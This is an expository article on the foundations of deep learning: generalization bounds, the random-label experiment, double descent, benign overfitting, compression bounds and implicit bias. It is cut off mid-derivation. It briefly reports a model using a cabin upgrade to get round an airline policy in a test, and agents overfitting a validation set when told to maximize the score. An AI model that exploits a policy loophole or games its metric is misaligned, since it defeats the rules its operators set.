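# The open foundational questions of machine learning: generalization, representation, optimization, and how objectives shape behaviour

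## How a neural network is trained, and what remains unexplained

Machine learning produces computer programs by adjusting them to fit data, instead of having people write out the rules. Most current systems, including the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that this computation depends on. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters.

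The training procedure can be described on one page, and an engineer can inspect every number it produces. But nobody can derive from it how well the finished network will do on new data, what the network will encode inside, or how it will behave in situations that training did not cover. The foundational questions of machine learning are about how the procedure leads to these results.

### The four ingredients

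Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a training run into four ingredients:

- The architecture is a formula f(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output. The symbol θ stands for all the parameters together.
- The data are examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each pairing an input with a desired output. They come from some source whose full distribution nobody knows.
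- The objective is a number L(θ) that scores the network on the data. When training tries to make the number small, researchers call it the loss.
- The update rule says how to change the parameters, given their current values. It comes with a starting point, usually random, and with settings such as the size of each step.

The basic update rule is gradient descent:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is the learning rate. Each step moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

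The one-parameter network f(x; θ) = θx shows how gradient descent works. For a single training example with x = 2 and y = 6, the squared-error loss is L(θ) = (2θ − 6)², and its slope is 4(2θ − 6). At θ = 1 the network outputs 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, the first step gives θ = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps approach θ = 3, where the loss is zero. With η = 0.25, the first step overshoots to θ = 5, where the loss is 16 again, and the next returns to θ = 1, so θ alternates between these two values forever. Any larger learning rate makes the loss grow.

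Large networks use the same idea with some additions. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first, computes all the slopes in one pass. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Most language models are trained with AdamW, a variant of SGD that rescales each parameter's step using running averages of its recent gradients. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six fully open language models, shows the scale of this training. The largest model has about 379 billion parameters, and its first stage of training took 450,000 steps, each on a batch of about 34 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

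### Training data, test data and data from elsewhere

Researchers minimize the loss on the training data in order to get a low loss on examples the network was not trained on. The expected loss on such examples is E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)], where ℓ is the loss on one example and the expectation is over the distribution the data come from. The generalization gap is this expected loss minus the loss on the training data. Because the distribution is unknown, researchers estimate the expected loss by setting some examples aside as test data and averaging the loss over them.

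Measuring a fixed model's error rate on independent test examples is a sound method. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95 percent probability. The inequality assumes that the test examples had no influence on the model, and this assumption can fail without anyone noticing. The maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard for customer-service agents, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because its file of demonstrations contained examples from the test set.

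Training loss can also fall without a matching fall in loss on new data. When the K2 Team halved the batch size in small trial models of three widths, the final training loss fell by 2.7, 5.1 and 3.4 percent. Loss on held-out data fell by 1.1 percent at the smallest width and 0.4 percent at the largest, but rose by 0.1 percent at the middle width.

A model's accuracy on test data from the same source as its training data is weak evidence of its accuracy on data from a different source. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a well-known case in which image classifiers recognized cows far more readily on grass than on a beach. If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, this problem will barely lower the test score. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a model encounters in use a distribution shift.

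### The stages of a language model

Language models go through several rounds of training, each starting from the parameters that the last one left.

Pretraining uses most of the computing power. The model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The K2 Team pretrained the largest K2-Horizon model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data while lengthening the passages the model could process at once.

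Supervised fine-tuning comes next in many recipes. An explainer from the University of New Mexico describes it as structurally similar to pretraining but with fundamentally different data, which now consists of demonstrations, such as a request followed by a good answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward r, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The goal is now to raise the expected reward, E[r(x, y)], where y is the model's answer. The reward applies to the whole output, and individual tokens no longer have targets. The training data also now depend on the parameters, because updating the model changes the outputs it generates.

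The order of the later training stages varies. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss project that ran fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then training on preferences between pairs of answers. To build its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialist models by reinforcement learning, merged their weights, and then fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations.

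### Why the result does not follow from the recipe

The K2 Team published 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 saved versions of the models, and logs from 58 training runs, so outsiders can look up nearly anything about how the models were made. But the team could not calculate a good learning rate. It trained small models at many different rates, found that the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of parameters, and extrapolated. It also saved the model about every 250 steps so that it could go back if the loss spiked. When it applied its reinforcement learning recipe for mathematics to its smallest model, the model's outputs lost their variety, and the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding.

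Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity, since nothing in the process is hidden. Even a network with two parameters shows some of this complexity. Let f(x) = abx, with the same single example as before, so that the loss is (2ab − 6)². The slope for a is 4b(2ab − 6) and the slope for b is 4a(2ab − 6), so how far each parameter moves depends on the other. At a = b = 0 both slopes are zero, so training never changes the parameters, though the loss is 36. Every pair with ab = 3 fits perfectly, and which pair training reaches depends on the starting point. With small steps, a start at (1, 1) ends near (1.73, 1.73), and a start at (2, 0.5) ends near (2.33, 1.29), although the two starting networks compute the same function. The difference doesn't matter here, because both trained networks compute 3x. In a large network, however, parameter settings that fit the training data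 equally well can give different outputs on all other inputs.

A theory of what training produces also needs at least some description of the data, but nobody can write down the distribution of English text or of photographs the way physicists can often write down the forces on an object. *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics*, an introduction for newcomers to the mathematical side of the field, concludes that no simple theory will cover all the choices in training at once. It describes progress as of 2025 as a few areas of understanding that are not yet connected.

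### Four questions

*Position* (2025), a paper on deep learning theory, lists the field's three traditional questions: how well networks can approximate the functions of interest, how to optimize their parameters, and why they avoid overfitting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) keeps these and adds a fourth group for newer topics, from robustness to training on preferences. The approximation question has the firmest answers, since theorems show that large enough networks can represent very broad classes of functions. Questions about what training produces are much more open.

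A hypothetical example helps to state the open questions. A software company fine-tunes a pretrained language model on 20,000 old support questions and its staff's answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, with a reward based on predicted customer ratings. In the old questions, everyone who asked for a refund happened to ask within thirty days of buying, and the staff always agreed. The company's rule is that it gives no refunds after thirty days.

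Neural networks usually do well on new questions from the same source as their training data, even though they are large enough to memorize that data instead. The support model has far more parameters than it needs to store all 20,000 answers, and networks of ordinary size can memorize even randomly assigned labels. A model that had only memorized its answers would be useless on new questions, so we need to explain why training finds a solution that generalizes when so many solutions do not.

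One open question is what the model encodes internally. As a question passes through the network, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations. Some pattern in these numbers may represent the purchase date or an angry tone, and later layers may or may not use it. Nguyen points out that the objects studied in other sciences have well-defined features, such as an electron's mass and spin, while a network's internal vectors have no such ready interpretation. Researchers do not agree on a formal definition of a feature.

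Gradient descent usually finds good parameters in large networks, and why it does is an open question. It uses only the local slope, so classical intuition suggests that it should get stuck somewhere poor on an irregular loss surface. There are also practical questions about why one optimizer or learning rate works better than another, and whether two that reach the same training loss produce the same model.

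How does the objective relate to later behaviour? Training scores only the outputs it samples, using a criterion written in advance. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 records a mild example under the heading of policy loopholes, which Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*. In a simulated airline support test, the policy banned changes to basic economy flights but let passengers change cabin class, and other classes allowed flight changes. The model used a cabin upgrade to get round the ban. The correct answer under the graders' rubric was a refusal, so the model lost marks, though a customer might consider the workaround good service.

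The refund rule connects these questions. "Always agree" and "agree within thirty days" fit the archive and score equally well on test questions drawn from it, but they give different answers to a customer who writes on day 45. Even a full explanation of why the model generalizes to the test questions would not show which rule it follows. That may depend on whether pretraining gave it a usable representation of dates, where the update rule moves the parameters when several solutions fit, and whether the ratings reward generosity.

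### What would count as an answer

People can mean different things when they say they understand some part of deep learning. Nguyen treats prediction, explanation and reliable operation as separate achievements, and also discusses mathematical guarantees. A result can meet one of these four standards without meeting the others.

A guarantee is a theorem that the error stays below a stated bound if certain conditions hold. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for the test score after training is over. Guarantees about training itself also exist, but Nguyen describes the standard bounds on generalization as loose and useful mainly for making it plausible that more data helps. Formal verification of a network's behaviour works best where someone can state exactly what counts as correct, which is possible for few support questions.

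An after-the-fact explanation accounts for a result that is already known. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) show how easy such explanations can be to produce. They "explained" two puzzling patterns in test performance by counting the prime numbers among the network's rounded parameters. In one pattern, the error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow; in the other, performance on new data jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. The count does track the curves, but the explanation is deliberately absurd. A researcher who tries enough quantities will always find one that fits. Jeffares and van der Schaar also note that computing every activation and gradient explains any network perfectly, in a sense, but provides no general understanding.

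The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it, which philosophers call accommodation. Philosophers still dispute the general principle, but the prime-number example makes a good case for it in this field. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a prediction of this kind. The team registered a forecast of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, based on smaller models that used 300 times less computing power than the full run. The forecast came within 0.2 percent. That is impressive, but a forecast of average loss doesn't show which refund rule a model has learned.

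People can often change a model's behaviour on purpose before they understand what causes it. Anthropic found that the loophole behaviour stopped when the policy stated more clearly that the airline meant to block every route to a change, and nobody needed to know what in training had produced the behaviour. Sometimes this control comes from theory. Simon and colleagues describe a way of scaling networks that lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one, though they add that the theory does not fully account for how well this works at practical sizes. The support company could likewise write the thirty-day rule into the model's instructions and test it on late requests, but it would have to find and test the next missing rule separately.

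## Why networks that could memorize their data still predict new data

According to classical statistics, people can trust a good fit to past data when the fitting method chooses from a set of functions too limited for one of them to match the data by luck. Large neural networks don't meet this condition but still predict new data well, so their success needs another explanation.

### The classical bound

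Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the margin of error for a test score, covers a single fixed model. On n independent examples, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Estimating a trained model's true error from its training examples requires a stronger result, because training uses those examples to choose the model. With enough candidate models, one will fit the examples by accident, and training may well select it.

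The classical remedy is to require that measured and true error agree for every candidate at once. With M candidates, the chance that at least one of them misses by more than ε is at most M times the chance for one. Setting this total to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

generalization gap ≤ √[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

Counting candidates doesn't work when there are infinitely many, so their capacity is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points into any two groups, provided the points aren't in a row, but no four points allow this, so the VC dimension is 3. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the central theorem that a bound holding for every possible source of data exists exactly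 when the VC dimension is finite. The bound gets tighter as the VC dimension shrinks. Capacity is not the same as the number of parameters, since the curves sin(αx) have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

Low capacity keeps the gap between training and test error small, but if the set of candidate models is too limited, even the best one does badly on both old and new data. This is why textbooks draw test error as a U-shaped function of capacity, with the best model somewhere in the middle.

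For real networks, the bound is far too loose to be useful. A small image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, takes about 53 million bits to specify, so ln M is about 36.6 million. With 50,000 training images, the bound on the gap is about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound would hold for any network, and researchers call such a bound vacuous. Reducing it to 1 would take 18 million images, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 1.8 billion.

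### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) undermined one defence of the classical account. The defence is that training reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express, so the effective set of candidates might be small even though the nominal set is huge. The experiment replaced every training label in standard image datasets with a random one, then trained the usual networks with the same optimizer and settings. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes.

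| Data and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The CIFAR-10 network has 1,649,402 parameters. Random labels slowed its training only by a small constant factor. The networks could even fit images of pure random noise. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the networks fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random ones. This means that the networks still learned from the labels that were still correct.

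If training could reach only a small set of functions, random labels would have produced a high training error, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. The experiment is also nearly a direct measurement of another classical quantity, Rademacher complexity, the average degree to which a set of candidate functions can match random labels. The measured value is near the maximum of 1.

Another possible explanation was regularization, which is any technique that discourages complicated fits, such as a penalty on large weights. The runs in the table used no regularization. Randomly cropping the training images and adding a weight penalty raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 89.05 percent, but the network generalizes well without them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images,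 that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the network they trained.

None of this contradicts the classical theorem, which gives a guarantee for sets of functions with limited capacity, even with the worst possible source of data. A method without that guarantee may still do well on the data people have in practice, but then something about the data and the method together must explain its success.

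### Double descent

Linear regression shows how a model that already fits its data exactly can improve as it grows. Suppose each example x has p independent features with variance 1, and the target is β·x plus noise of variance σ². A learner fits n examples by least squares. Its excess error is its average squared error on new examples minus σ², the error no method can avoid.

When p is smaller than n, a single coefficient vector fits best. When p is larger than n, infinitely many vectors fit the data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero ends at the shortest one, the minimum-norm solution. If the features are Gaussian, the average excess error has an exact formula on each side:

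- For p < n − 1 it is σ²p/(n − p − 1).
- For p > n + 1 it is ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1).

As p approaches n from below, the fit becomes just flexible enough to pass through every noisy point. Some directions in feature space hardly vary in the sample, and the fit needs very large coefficients along them to reproduce the noise. Beyond the peak, many fits are exact, and the minimum-norm fit needs only small coefficients, so the noise adds less error. But this fit also has a new source of error, because the n examples span only n of the p directions and it has no component along the others. On average, it misses a share 1 − n/p of the signal.

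With n = 100, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the formulas give these values:

| Features p | Missed signal | Effect of noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 98 | 0 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1000 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Test error falls steeply after the peak but never returns to the 0.26 of the 50-feature model. By 1,000 features it is rising again, towards 1, the error of a model that always predicts zero. The signal in this example is spread over all directions with no pattern, so a preference for short coefficient vectors does not help to recover it. The second descent reaches a lower error than the first only if the signal lies in the directions the method favours.

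Test error often falls again as a model grows past the size at which it can fit its training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues made this pattern, called double descent, famous in 2019 with neural networks, decision trees and ensembles. In some of their cases, the error ends up below the minimum of the classical U-shaped curve. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces the peak between the two descents to 1989 work by Opper and colleagues. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 critique by Curth and colleagues, which does not cover deep networks but shows that several of the non-neural curves return to the ordinary U shape when capacity is measured by an effective number of parameters.

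### Benign overfitting

The same regression method works well with different features. Suppose the signal depends only on ten strong features, each with variance 1, and the other 10,000 features are weak, each with variance 0.0001. There are still 100 examples, with ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. A weak feature needs a coefficient 100 times larger than a strong one to have the same effect on the prediction, so the exact fit with the smallest coefficient norm uses the strong features to fit the signal.

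The fit must still reproduce the noise in each of the 100 targets, and it uses the weak features to do so. Every example has its own pattern of 10,000 weak values, and the patterns of different examples are almost perpendicular, so the fit can add a correction that changes the prediction at one training example and barely changes it anywhere else. The excess error is about 0.03, of which the memorized noise contributes only about 0.0025. Ordinary regression on the ten strong features alone, which memorizes nothing, does about as well.

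When a model fits its training data exactly, noise included, and still predicts new data well, researchers call this benign overfitting. Bartlett and colleagues analysed the linear case in 2020 by looking at how variance is spread across the features. Overfitting is benign only when the method suits the data. If the signal were in the low-variance features instead, the same procedure would miss about 99 percent of it.

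The memorized labels so far have been useless noise that the model can store without much harm, but many systems need to memorize. The support company's model should learn a general rule about refunds and also remember arbitrary facts, such as which product has a two-year guarantee. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a model of this double task that can be solved with equations.

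Each of the n inputs is a random Gaussian vector x in d dimensions. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule, the sign of w\*·x for a hidden vector w\*. With probability ε, the label is a coin flip, which represents a fact to be memorized. The training data doesn't mark which labels are facts, so it looks exactly like noisy data, but the researchers test the learner both on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the facts it was trained on.

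A plain linear classifier cannot both learn the rule and store the facts well at any strength of regularization, since a vector close to w\* gets about half the facts wrong. Kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity K between a new input and each training input, can do both. In high dimensions, only two properties of K matter. Its slope for nearly perpendicular inputs, μ₁², lets the model learn the rule. The extra similarity that an input has with itself, μ⋆², lets the model store a fact without disturbing its other predictions, as the weak features did in the regression example.

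For squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the best balance between the two:

μ₁²/μ⋆² = 1 / [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]

With 10 percent facts, the ratio is about 1.07, so the two parts should be nearly equal. A kernel with this balance memorizes every fact and also learns the rule as well as any kernel in this family trained with squared error. At about 2.2 examples per dimension, its error on the rule is 20.8 percent, compared with 20.1 percent for the best possible method. A kernel with a larger μ₁² can match that error only with regularization that keeps it from memorizing some of the facts, while one with a smaller μ₁² memorizes them all but learns the rule less well.

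However, kernels improve more slowly than the best possible method when examples are plentiful. Quadrupling the number of examples halves a kernel's error, while the best method's error falls to a quarter. Nobody knows whether some network can reach the faster rate and also memorize the facts.

The same paper describes an experiment with trained networks. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were the random labels on 1,228 pictures of cars, out of 6,144 training pictures. After training, the researchers froze the internal representation and refitted only the last linear layer with varying regularization. With a random, untrained representation, the regularization that worked best on new cats and dogs gave wrong labels to a substantial fraction of the cars, while with the representation from a trained four-layer network, the best regularization still reproduced every car's label.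 Training had produced something like the favourable balance in the equations, but the theory does not explain how.

### Bounds that charge for the network training found

The classical bound charges for every function that the network could have become. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds charge only for the one that training produced. Before seeing the data, someone assigns each possible network h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Each network then gets a share δP(h) of the allowed failure probability, instead of an equal share. Putting this into Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for all networks at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

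true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A convenient choice is to fix a file format in advance and give a network h that takes B bits the prior weight P(h) = 2^(−B). Then ln(1/P(h)) is 0.693 × B, and a network with a short file gets a tight bound however many parameters it has. (An ordinary file needs a small correction so that the prior weights do not add up to more than 1.) In practice, researchers train the network, round its parameters coarsely or confine them to a few directions, and measure the file size and training error of the compressed version. The full PAC-Bayes version covers a network chosen at random from a distribution Q over many similar, acceptable networks. It replaces ln(1/P(h)) with KL(Q‖P), the divergence between Q and the prior P. This saves bits when many nearby parameter settings work equally well, because the description need not single out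 one of them.

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the raw file is 53 million bits, or 6.6 megabytes. With 50,000 examples, the complexity term drops below 1 only for files under about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. Trained networks compress very well, however. Wilson cites a 2022 bound by Lotfi and colleagues that puts the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. In the simple form above, a bound that low would require a file of about 4,000 bits, even with no training errors.

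These bounds also give the right result for random labels. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain the information in those labels, about 166,000 bits, however it is compressed. The complexity term is then at least 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing useful for predicting new labels.

They do less well with benign overfitting in the strict sense, where the network memorizes some wrong labels and still predicts nearly as well as possible. Suppose there are two classes and 10 percent of the labels are flipped at random. A network that fits all of them must store which labels were flipped, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. The simple bound then cannot fall below about 40 percent error, however much data there is, although the best achievable error on such labels is 10 percent. The bound counts every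 bit used to memorize noise, even though the regression example shows that memorizing noise can be almost harmless.

### A bound for language models

Language models raise a different problem because neighbouring tokens are not independent examples. Bounds that treated whole documents as the examples required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded their performance. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds how much the average loss would change if each token were redrawn while the text before it stayed the same.

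Their models are also not overparameterized in the way the image classifiers are. A compute-optimal model, one whose size and data give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing power, sees about 20 tokens for each parameter. (The largest K2-Horizon model saw about 40.) The bound rests on three measurable quantities:

- The number of parameters per token, about 1/20, times the bits kept for each parameter, gives the complexity C.
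- The loss variation Σ measures how widely the loss on individual tokens is scattered around what the model itself would expect.
- The quantization gap is the loss added by rounding the parameters to a few bits.

With a vocabulary of V tokens, the result is:

loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

The √(2C) term comes from a technical step that keeps the loss on any one token bounded. In a typical case with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C is about 0.1. The four added terms are then roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which sum to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the loss −ln p). The training loss is about 2, so the bound is about 3.8. This is informative, because the bound would be vacuous only at about 11, the loss of random guessing. But it allows a gap nearly as large as the training loss, and the gaps that researchers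 observe are tiny by comparison.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters. The bound improves with model size, but only because two small terms, the loss variation and the quantization gap, shrink. The two large terms stay the same at a fixed number of bits per parameter. To get a stronger result, they measured how much information a model takes in during training, using the area between its loss curve and its final loss. This amount grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, while the data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the information per token falls. For the Pythia models, this method gives a looser bound than rounding does. According to the fitted curves, it becomes tighter only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

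### Why research agents do not overfit their benchmarks

Compression also helps to explain why most improvements on old benchmarks have carried over to new test sets built for them, even though absolute accuracy dropped. This is surprising because researchers reuse the same benchmarks for years and keep whatever scores best, which should favor models that fit the benchmark's quirks.

Roth (2026), in *Why don't machine learning research agents overfit?*, proposes that successful research strategies are too short to hold memorized data, whether they come from AI agents or human research communities. The evidence comes from *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). In that study, an AI agent improved models on eight tasks, from census data to language modelling, using scores on a validation set (data held back for comparing models). Another agent compressed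 each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then received only the prompt and the training data. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, its model came within 5 percent of the original's score or beat it. With an empty prompt, the fresh agent only matched the original agent's first attempt.

In a separate test, the searching agent received only one bit after each attempt, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. On all eight tasks, it did as well as agents that received full scores. One-bit answers also give a tight guarantee, because few sequences of answers are possible. After seven improvements in 50 attempts, with 5,000 validation examples, the basic bound on the gap is 4.7 percentage points. For a 32-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000, the same kind of bound is about 19 points, because it counts every possible string of tokens, including meaningless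 ones.

An experiment that could have refuted this account also supported it. Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on untouched data. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed to reproduce the results at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

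The explanation may fail if the language model behind the agents saw the validation data during pretraining, because a short prompt could then retrieve far more information than the prompt itself contains. The explanation also covers only the influence of the validation set. The models the agents train may have memorized all their training data, and a short recipe does not explain why those models generalize.

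### Does deep learning need a new theory of generalization?

Wilson argues that the ability to fit noise and still generalize does not set deep networks apart. His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x, such as the sum of γʲwⱼ² with γ > 1, where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. It fits a straight line when the points lie on one, because higher powers would only add to the penalty, but it can also fit pure noise. Wilson calls this preference for simple solutions, without ruling out complex ones, a soft inductive bias. He also shows that a Gaussian process, a classical method with no trained layers, reproduces the behaviour of networks on partly random CIFAR-10 labels. Double descent appears in linear models too, and the basic compression bound has been in textbooks for years. He thinks deep networks are distinctive in other ways, such as their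 ability to learn their own representations.

The historical part of this case is convincing. Zhang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a precise measure under which these enormous models are simple, and compressed size is such a measure. But a bound computed after training takes the network's compressibility as given, so it does not explain why training found a compressible network rather than another that fits the data. Finzi and colleagues concede that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". Wilson likewise calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

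Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the related objection that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole set of candidate models, while the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the single model that training produces. They know of no theorem connecting this second kind of simplicity to generalization, and they think using the same word for both makes the gap easy to overlook.

The compression bound holds because only a few networks can have short files in a format fixed before seeing the data. The proof does not require these networks to be simple in any everyday sense, and it would hold equally well for a format that gave the shortest files to the most bizarre networks. The bound does not explain why networks trained on photographs have short files in ordinary formats. This is the fact that most needs explaining, and it depends on the photographs and the training.

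### What an answer would require

An answer would be a measure of complexity that researchers can compute in advance and that ranks real networks correctly by how well they will generalize to new data from the same source. Zhang and colleagues' results already contain a small test. Three of their networks fit CIFAR-10 perfectly without regularization:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
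| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% |
| Three fully connected layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% |

Counting parameters wrongly ranks AlexNet first and cannot explain a 33-point spread between networks of similar size. The norm of the solution also fails to predict test error in at least one case. Using a kernel method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues got 1.2 percent test error from a minimum-norm solution of norm 220. After they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6 percent.

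The measure must also take the labels into account. The Inception network's gap between training and test accuracy is about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Its architecture and settings are the same in both runs, so a measure based on these alone can't explain the difference. Compressed size distinguishes the two runs, but only after training. Researchers would also need to choose the measure before they see the results, or they could end up with another prime-number explanation.

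Such a measure already exists for linear regression. Formulas give the error before any fitting, using the number of examples, the number of features, the noise and the size of the signal. When the features are unequal, the error also depends on which ones are strong and whether the signal lies in them. A deep network builds its own features as it trains, so nobody can yet supply that information beforehand.

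## Which solutions training prefers, and in what sense they are simple

When many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, the update rule and the starting point determine which of them training reaches. Researchers call this selection implicit bias, because no term in the loss accounts for it. For a few simple models, they have proved exactly which solution gradient descent selects. Deep networks seem to learn simple functions, but "simple" has several definitions, which can conflict.

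### Regression and classification with linear models

In linear regression with more features than examples, gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm fit. Each gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the coefficients stay in the space those inputs span, which contains only one exact fit. Suppose the only example is x = (2, 1) with target 5. Any coefficients (w₁, w₂) with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it exactly, and every step moves along the direction (2, 1). Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (2, 1), the minimum-norm fit. Starting from (−1, 2), it ends at (1, 3), which also fits exactly. For the new input (1, 0), the first solution predicts 2 and the second predicts 1.

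Classification works differently because the usual loss never reaches zero. If a linear model gives an example the score w·x and the label y is +1 or −1, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)), which keeps falling as the score grows in the right direction. When some straight boundary separates the two classes, the weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction affects which class the model predicts. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of a specific vector:

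ŵ = the shortest w with yₙ w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every training example n

This is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. As the weights grow, the loss on distant examples becomes negligible compared with the loss on the nearest ones, so the nearest ones eventually determine the gradient. The result holds for any starting point and any small enough learning rate.

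The convergence is extremely slow. After t steps, the gap between the current and final directions is typically proportional to 1/ln t, while the loss falls as 1/t. Halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest this is why test accuracy can keep improving long after the training error has reached zero. Meanwhile, the loss on new data may rise, because larger weights increase the model's confidence in its remaining wrong predictions.

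A different optimizer can select a different boundary. Suppose the only training example is (2, 1), with a positive label. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights along (2, 1) and uses both features. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope, uses only the first. The new input (−1, 3) then gets a positive score from gradient descent and a negative one from coordinate descent. Adam also changes which boundary training favours, so the theorem does not cover language models trained with AdamW.

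Parts of the result extend to deeper networks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports the same bias for deep networks without nonlinearities. *Position* describes work by Lyu and Li on homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR, the margin kept growing after the networks had fitted the data. But the guarantee is weaker for these networks, because the limit only has to satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, which a solution with a poor margin can also satisfy.

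### Deep linear networks learn strong patterns first

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in sequence, with no nonlinearity between them. It can compute only linear functions, but each layer's updates depend on the other layers, as in the two-parameter network f(x) = abx. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the equations for how the weights change during training in the two-layer case. It assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and small starting weights aligned with the patterns in the data.

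These patterns, called modes, come from the singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and outputs. Each mode links one direction among the inputs to one among the outputs, and its singular value s measures its strength. In an example from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the outputs are properties such as "can move" and "has petals". One mode separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate bird from fish and flower from tree.

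Let a be the strength with which the network currently reproduces a mode. It grows at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ, where τ sets the unit of time, so growth is slow when the network has learned almost nothing of the mode and slow again when little is left to learn. From a starting value a₀, the solution is

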